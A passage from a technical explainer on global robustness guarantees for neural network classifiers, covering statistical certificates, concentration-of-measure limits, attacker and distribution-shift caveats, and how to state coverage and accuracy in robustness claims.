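Since n appears on both sides, they find the smallest solution numerically. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset, and here it is 2. With three points, any region that contains both the point with the largest r(x) and the point with the lowest confidence must also contain the third, so no region can pick out only those two.

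The input's dimension, the number of classes and the type of classifier don't appear in the formula, because the chart records only two numbers per input. With β = 0.005, Blohm and colleagues use 989,534 samples for η = 0.0001 and 31,635 for η = 0.0025. If ε and κ were fixed in advance, about 53,000 clean samples would be enough at η = 0.0001, so covering all choices of ε and κ at once takes about 19 times as many.

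The net limits the share of all inputs that are both confident and non-robust. If confident inputs are rare, a large share of them could still be non-robust. The method therefore also uses the sample to confirm that at least a share c of inputs reach the confidence threshold, with another error rate of 0.005. The requirement then holds with p = η/c. With η = 0.0001 and c = 0.01, the method guarantees that fewer than 1% of confident inputs are non-robust, at an overall error rate of 1%. With η = 0.0025 and c = 0.05, the limit is 5%.

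The same sample also gives a lookup table that lists, for each confidence level, the smallest r(x) among sampled inputs with at least that confidence. A new input gets the radius listed for its confidence. The probability that its true r(x) is smaller than this radius is below η times the number of different radii in the table.

Having many distinct radii can make the bound too large to be useful. In the running example, r(x) rises steadily with confidence, so almost every sampled input adds a new radius, and with 31,635 samples the bound is far above 1. Rounding the radii down to multiples of 0.5 leaves at most ten of them and lowers the bound to 2.5%. The tables in the paper's experiments had between 3 and 60 radii without rounding.

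#### Experiments

Blohm and colleagues ran the method 230 times on 40 networks and compared the results with 10,000 unseen test images. Half of the networks had standard training and half had a form of adversarial training. The local check was either projected gradient descent (PGD), which is an attack, or auto_LiRPA, which is a verifier. The table shows how many runs were consistent with the guarantee on test images, first for standard and then for adversarial training.

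| Network | Parameters | Local check | Consistent, standard | Consistent, adversarial | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | PGD | 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 8.3 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 245 to 246 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | PGD | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 4.5 to 133 |
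| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | PGD | 25 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 39 to 308 |

Of the 230 runs, 211 were consistent. The other 19 make up about 8%, although the intended error rate was 1%. The violations were small. In the worst case, 1.7% of the confident test images had a smaller radius than promised, against a limit of 1%. At the highest confidence levels, this share may be calculated from only about 100 test images, so one or two images can change whether a run passes.

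The meaning of the result depends on whether the local check uses PGD or the verifier. PGD searches for a nearby input with a different label and may miss the closest one, so it can only overestimate r(x). The PGD runs, including all those on CIFAR-10, therefore report the distance to the closest such input this attack found, and a stronger attack may find a closer one. The verifier can only underestimate r(x), so no input within the radius it reports has a different label.

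The samples also didn't come from the true distribution of images, because Blohm and colleagues made them by adding random noise to validation images. On MNIST, the 989,534 samples were noisy copies of about 12,000 images, roughly 82 copies of each. The theorem treats them as independent samples of noisy validation images, which are less varied than a million different digits would be.

They prove a version of the guarantee for this situation. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the real one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. The limit on the share of non-robust inputs then rises from η/c to

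$$\frac{\eta + \Lambda}{c - \Lambda}$$

With the PGD settings, the limit is 1% at Λ = 0, 12% at Λ = 0.001 and over 100% at Λ = 0.005. The real Λ is probably close to 1, because noise almost never produces the exact pixel values of a stored 8-bit image. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about real images in these experiments. However, the proof only requires the two distributions to be similar on the chart of radius and confidence. The test results suggest that they usually are, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

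### Why many inputs may have to be near a boundary

For some distributions, no useful classifier can have a low non-robust share. Suppose the d input features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the inputs. Then at least 68% of inputs are within L2 distance 1 of an input with the other label, for any such classifier and any d.

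This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take any set that contains half of the probability, and add everything within a distance r of it. The inequality says that the enlarged set has a probability of at least Φ(r), where Φ(r) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below r. Since Φ(1) is 0.841, the inputs labelled A and everything within 1 of them make up at least 84.1% of the total. At least 34.1% of all inputs are therefore labelled B and within 1 of A. The same argument with the labels swapped gives another 34.1%, so the total is

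$$2\Phi(1) - 1 \approx 0.683$$

A classifier that cuts the space in half with a flat boundary through the centre reaches exactly this figure. Any other equal split leaves at least as many inputs near the boundary. With ten equally common labels, at least 89% of inputs are within distance 1 of an input with a different label.

A distance of 1 is small when the number of features, d, is large. With 784 features, as in MNIST, a typical input is about 28 from the centre and about 40 from another typical input.

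With the flat boundary, 68% of inputs have a point with a different label within a distance of 1, but moving an input that far in a random direction rarely changes its label. With 784 features, such a move usually shifts the input only about 1/28 towards or away from the boundary, and the label changes in about 1.1% of cases. With 10,000 features, the label changes in about 0.3% of cases, while the 68% share stays the same.

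*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Zhang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2019) describes the general property behind such results. A space is concentrated if any set with a small probability, such as 1%, is a small distance from almost all inputs, such as 99% of them. For Gaussian inputs, that distance is at most 4.65, regardless of the number of features. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong can be such a set, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on Gaussian inputs has a mistake within 4.65 of at least 99% of inputs.

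The conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution, which may be different for real data. Suppose each of two classes forms a Gaussian cluster, and the cluster centres are 10 apart. With a flat boundary halfway between them, only about 0.003% of inputs are within 1 of the other label. Large gaps between classes, like those that Yang and colleagues measured in image datasets, would also leave few inputs close to the other label.

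A classifier can also be robust on more inputs when some features vary more than others. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, a boundary that splits the inputs on that feature leaves only 8% of them within distance 1 of the other label. The classifier can use this only if the feature is relevant to the true classes.

One way to apply the theory to images is through a generative model. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* describes a 2018 result by Fawzi and colleagues, which assumes that a generator with a small Lipschitz constant turns Gaussian random numbers into images. If that constant is K and the classifier splits the generated images in half, at least 68% of them are within K of an image with the other label, because two sets of random numbers that are 1 apart produce images at most K apart. But a generator that produces well-separated classes from one continuous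 cloud of random numbers has to change steeply somewhere, which makes K large and the bound weak.

Zhang, Mahloujifar and colleagues instead estimate concentration from samples of the data, without a generator. This avoids assuming a Gaussian distribution, but the estimate still depends on whether the samples represent the inputs the classifier will receive.

### Attackers and changing conditions

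An attacker looks for changes that alter the label rather than choosing them at random. In the Gaussian example with 784 features, only 1.1% of random changes of size 1 alter the label, but an attacker can alter it for 68% of inputs with a change of the same size. A low rate under random changes is therefore evidence of robustness to sensor noise and similar disturbances, but not to attacks. Mangal and colleagues explicitly limit their definition to non-adversarial settings.

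Even for natural disturbances, a uniform distribution over all small changes is only a guess, because dust on a lens or a failing sensor may produce some changes much more often than others. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of risk for when the distribution is unknown.

The random-change rate also applies to only one attempt per input. If 1% of the random changes to an image alter its label, someone who can submit 299 randomly altered copies has a 95% chance of changing the label at least once, without knowing anything about the network.

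A bound on the non-robust share is stronger, because the local check covers the worst change to each input. The bound protects against an attacker who has to alter whatever input arrives, but an attacker who can also choose the original input may look for a non-robust one. At a non-robust share of 0.1%, trying 693 random inputs gives an even chance of finding one. An attacker with a copy of the network can search offline, where the operator can't detect the search or limit the number of attempts.

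All of these probabilities can change even if the classifier stays the same. If the inputs in the running example were distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, the non-robust share would rise from 10% to 50%, and the random-change rate from 2.5% to 12.5%.

If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most Λ, the non-robust share can rise by at most Λ. This keeps a share of 0.1% small only if the shift is tiny, since Λ = 0.05 already allows 5.1%. It can be more useful to limit how much more likely any set of inputs becomes. If that limit is a factor of w, the non-robust share can also grow by at most a factor of w. In the running example, inputs between −1 and 1 become five times as likely, and the non-robust share also rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%. An operator who expects night-time images to become at most three times as common, and no others to become more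 common, could therefore aim for a third of the acceptable share during testing.

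## Choosing a definition and checking that it is not empty

Most of the repaired definitions forbid label changes for inputs in a covered set S. S may contain the inputs that the classifier labels with confidence above a threshold, the inputs on which it doesn't abstain, or the inputs in a data region. The one-sided version requires that no change of up to ε alters the label of an input in S, even if the changed input is outside S. The two-sided version requires this only when the changed input is also in S.

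Removing inputs from S weakens both guarantees, and if S is empty, both hold automatically. The choice of definition therefore depends on what the system does with inputs outside S, and every guarantee needs a check that S contains enough inputs to make it useful.

### How the definitions relate

A two-sided confidence threshold and an abstaining classifier are the same thing described in two ways. Take any classifier F and let it abstain whenever its confidence is κ or lower:

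$$G_\kappa(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two inputs within ε of each other violate the abstention requirement for $G_\kappa$ exactly when both have confidence above κ and their labels differ. The same pairs violate the two-sided requirement for F. In the running example, abstaining on inputs from −0.25 to 0.25 is the same as rejecting every answer with confidence 0.562 or less.

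A proof for one definition can therefore also establish another. For example, Athavale and colleagues' two-sided proof for the HAR network at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9 also shows that the network meets Leino and colleagues' abstention requirement at that radius if it abstains whenever its confidence is at or below 0.9.

Leino and colleagues' construction guarantees more than their definition requires. Each accepted input is locally robust at ε/2, so the one-sided promise holds at ε/2. On a convex domain, the midpoint argument then gives the two-sided promise at ε.

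The converse fails. Suppose A's lead over B is 10x for positive x and 0.1x for negative x, and the domain runs from −10 to 10. Let S contain the inputs with a margin above 0.5, which are those above 0.05 and those below −5. Inputs in S with different labels are more than 5 apart, so the two-sided promise holds at ε = 5. But the one-sided promise fails at half that radius, and even at 0.1, because a change of 0.1 moves 0.06 to −0.04, where the label is different.

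A one-sided guarantee also limits the non-robust share. If S contains a share c of the inputs, at most a share 1 − c can have a differently labelled input within ε. In the running example, the smallest one-sided threshold covers 90% of the domain, and the non-robust share is exactly 10%. A two-sided guarantee doesn't give this limit, because its smallest threshold covers 95% of the domain while the non-robust share is still 10%.

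The 2026 algorithm of Athavale and colleagues accepts a separate threshold for each input, so it also allows requirements between the one-sided and two-sided versions. In the running example at ε = 0.5, any two margin thresholds that add up to at least 0.5 work. For example, if one input needs a confidence above 0.6, the other needs only 0.524. This could suit a system that acts on any answer with confidence above 0.524 but takes irreversible actions only above 0.6. A small change to the input could then never turn an answer confident enough for an irreversible action into a different answer that the system would act on.

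### The definitions side by side

The following table applies each definition to the running example at ε = 0.5. The data region R consists of [−5, −1] and [1, 5], and the probabilities assume that every input in the domain is equally likely.

| Definition | What it exempts | What it promises for changes of up to ε | Running example | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | Every label stays the same | Fails for −0.1 and 0.1 | Nothing, but on a convex domain only constant classifiers qualify |
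| Score tolerance | Nothing | No score changes by more than t | t = 0.5 | Change labels where the margin is 2t or less |
| One-sided threshold | Inputs at or below κ | Every label above κ stays the same | κ = 0.622, covers 90% | Change labels at or below κ, or lower an input's confidence |
| Two-sided threshold | Pairs with an input at or below κ | No confident answer becomes a different confident answer | κ = 0.562, covers 95% | Turn a confident answer into a different, uncertain one |
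| Abstention | Pairs with an input that gets ⊥ | No named class becomes another | ⊥ from −0.25 to 0.25, names a class for 95% | Force abstentions |
| Region, original-only | Original inputs outside R | Every label in R stays the same | Holds, covers 80% | Start from an input outside R |
| Region, both inputs | Pairs with an input outside R | No input in R becomes a differently labelled input in R | Holds, covers 80% | Change a label by moving the input out of R |
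| Non-robust share | A share p of inputs | Every other input keeps its label | p = 10% | Look for an input in that share |
| Random-change rate | A share p of random changes | Other random changes keep the label | p = 2.5% | Search for a change that works |

The coverage figures in different rows aren't directly comparable. The two-sided threshold covers more of the domain than the one-sided threshold because it guarantees less about each input.

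### Measuring coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the probability that an input is in S, and covered accuracy is the probability that the classifier is right about an input in S:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(x \in S), \qquad \text{covered accuracy} = \Pr\big(F(x) = y \mid x \in S\big)$$

Both should come from inputs like those the system will receive. A random point in the space of all images is almost always noise, so coverage of random points is little evidence of coverage on photographs.

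Verified-robust accuracy is coverage multiplied by covered accuracy, so it doesn't determine either one. The 2021 results of Leino and colleagues give only a range for each, because the classifier might accept all the inputs that its underlying network gets wrong, or none of them:

| Dataset | L2 radius | Verified-robust accuracy | Underlying network wrong | Possible coverage | Covered accuracy at least |
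|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 62.8% | 3.0% | 62.8 to 65.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 58.4% | 23.0% | 58.4 to 81.4% | 71.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | 22.4% | 64.5% | 22.4 to 86.9% | 25.8% |

The Tiny-ImageNet figures could come from a classifier that answers rarely and is always right, or from one that answers often and is usually wrong, so a report should give coverage and covered accuracy separately.

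If a paper doesn't report coverage, readers can still use the highest margin in the dataset to check whether the guarantee covers any of the images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report this margin beside their thresholds, both averaged over classes. In 11 of their 36 MNIST tests, the highest margin is below even the lower bound on the smallest valid threshold. These include every test with rotation or shifts and most that alter a 9 × 9 patch near the centre. In these 11 tests, the guarantee probably covers few or no dataset images. In the others, it may still cover only a few, because a single image classified with very high confidence is enough to raise the maximum.

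Coverage should also be broken down by class. If the domain in the example with unequal slopes runs only from −5 to 5, the covered inputs are those above 0.05, which make up 49.5% of the domain but include none with label B. The two-sided promise then holds at every radius simply because all covered inputs have the same label.

A verifier can help find such cases. It can compute the largest margin that each class can reach using only one copy of the network, and at least two classes should exceed the threshold. Another test is to raise ε until it spans the whole domain. A useful guarantee should fail at that radius, because the two-sided promise holds there only if all covered inputs have the same label, and the one-sided promise holds only if S is empty or the classifier is constant.

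### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the softmax confidences but not the labels. The table below shows the effect on the running example at ε = 0.5, with a one-sided threshold.

| Scores multiplied by | Highest confidence | Smallest valid κ | Coverage at that κ | Coverage at κ = 0.7 | Requirement at κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.512 | 90% | 0% | Holds, but is empty |
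| 1 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 90% | 83% | Holds |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.993 | 90% | 98% | Fails |

A requirement that specifies only κ = 0.7 can thus be empty, useful or false for networks that give identical answers. Coverage at the smallest valid threshold is 90% in every row, so it is a better basis for comparing the networks.

With more than two classes, even that figure can depend on the scale if the threshold is on softmax confidence. Suppose there are three classes. On one input, the top score exceeds both others by 1. On another, it exceeds one by 0.8 and the other by much more. The confidences are 0.58 and 0.69, but multiplying all the scores by 10 makes the first input's confidence the higher one. Margin thresholds avoid this problem because rescaling never changes the order of the margins.

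Developers often divide a trained network's scores by a constant to bring its confidence closer to its accuracy, a method called temperature scaling. If they do this after verification, they have to divide a proven margin threshold by the same constant, and they need a new conversion or a new proof for a softmax threshold.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coverage. A perfectly calibrated network with 0.71 accuracy has an average confidence of 0.71, which is below the 0.75 threshold that Athavale and colleagues found for German Credit in 2024.

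### Comparing accuracy with the most common class

Ordinary accuracy, like verified-robust accuracy, means little without the share of the most common class, because a constant classifier can match that share.

The 2024 paper doesn't report class shares. The table below uses approximate, commonly quoted figures for the full datasets.

| Network | Reported accuracy | Approximate share of the most common class |
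|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.71 | 0.70 (good credit risk) |
| Adult | 0.77 | 0.76 (income of $50,000 or less) |
| Law School | 0.94 | 0.95 (passed the bar exam) |

All three networks are about as accurate as a constant classifier. The paper doesn't make this comparison; it is an inference, and the class shares in the paper's test data may differ because Athavale and colleagues removed incomplete records. A one-point difference on German Credit is also too small to interpret, because even a test on all 1,000 records would have a standard error of about 1.4 points.

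The comparison strengthens the earlier suspicion that the Adult and Law School networks give everyone the same label, or at least give the same label to people who share the same categorical features. The German Credit network uses both labels, since the verifier found counterexamples, but its accuracy gives little evidence that it has learned to tell good risks from bad ones.

The Law School network also shows why one check isn't enough. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues found inputs above the confidence threshold for this network, so its guarantee isn't empty in that sense, but a constant classifier could pass the same check. Counting how often the network gives each label on the test set would show whether it behaves like a constant classifier, and measuring accuracy for each true class would show whether it recognises the rarer one.

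### Matching the definition to the use

**A system with human review.** A two-sided threshold or an abstaining classifier is usually enough if the system rejects every answer outside S. The reviewers need enough capacity to handle the extra rejections during an attack, which can raise the rejection rate from 5% of inputs to 15% in the running example.

A system that must always answer needs a one-sided guarantee, and its specification should set a minimum coverage because the guarantee does not protect labels outside S. The system can instead return a default class wherever it would otherwise abstain, but only if that class is acceptable in every situation. Small input changes can then switch an answer to or from the default, but not between two other classes. This resembles the targeted requirement of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen.

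If a system faces an attacker, knowing how often random changes alter its classifications isn't enough. Knowing that only a small share of inputs are non-robust may not be enough either if the attacker can choose the original input. A guarantee that applies only when both the original and changed inputs lie in a given region offers little protection unless the system can detect and reject inputs outside that region.

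The certificate's own error rate matters too. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, and its certificate holds with high probability. Leino and colleagues put the usual error rate at around 0.1%, and an attacker who can resubmit an input may get a new chance of a false certificate each time. On CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing reached a verified-robust accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 58.4% for Leino and colleagues' method, but it was far slower, at about 3.7 seconds per image. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reached only 16.9%, compared with 22.4% for their method.

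For a system that faces only noise, a random-change rate is usually the most relevant measure, as long as the random changes resemble the real disturbances. A worst-case guarantee would also work, but it could reject a network whose failures almost never occur in practice.

### What a claim should state

Any claim of global robustness should include:

- the full definition, including whether it is one-sided or two-sided and which inputs it exempts
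- ε, the distance it uses, and the scale of the inputs
- the threshold or tolerance, what it measures, and any rescaling of the scores
- coverage on named data, overall and for each class
- accuracy on the covered inputs, beside the share of the most common class among them
- whether the evidence is a proof, a statistical test or a failed attack, with the error rate of any test
- the number format in which the network runs

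For the running example, suppose that the true dividing line is at 1 and that all inputs from −5 to 5 are equally likely. A complete claim could then read:

With scores x and 0, changing an input by up to 0.5 does not alter its label if its margin is above 0.5. These inputs make up 90% of the domain and 90% of the inputs with each label. The network classifies 94.4% of them correctly, compared with 55.6% for always answering B. The proof assumes exact arithmetic.
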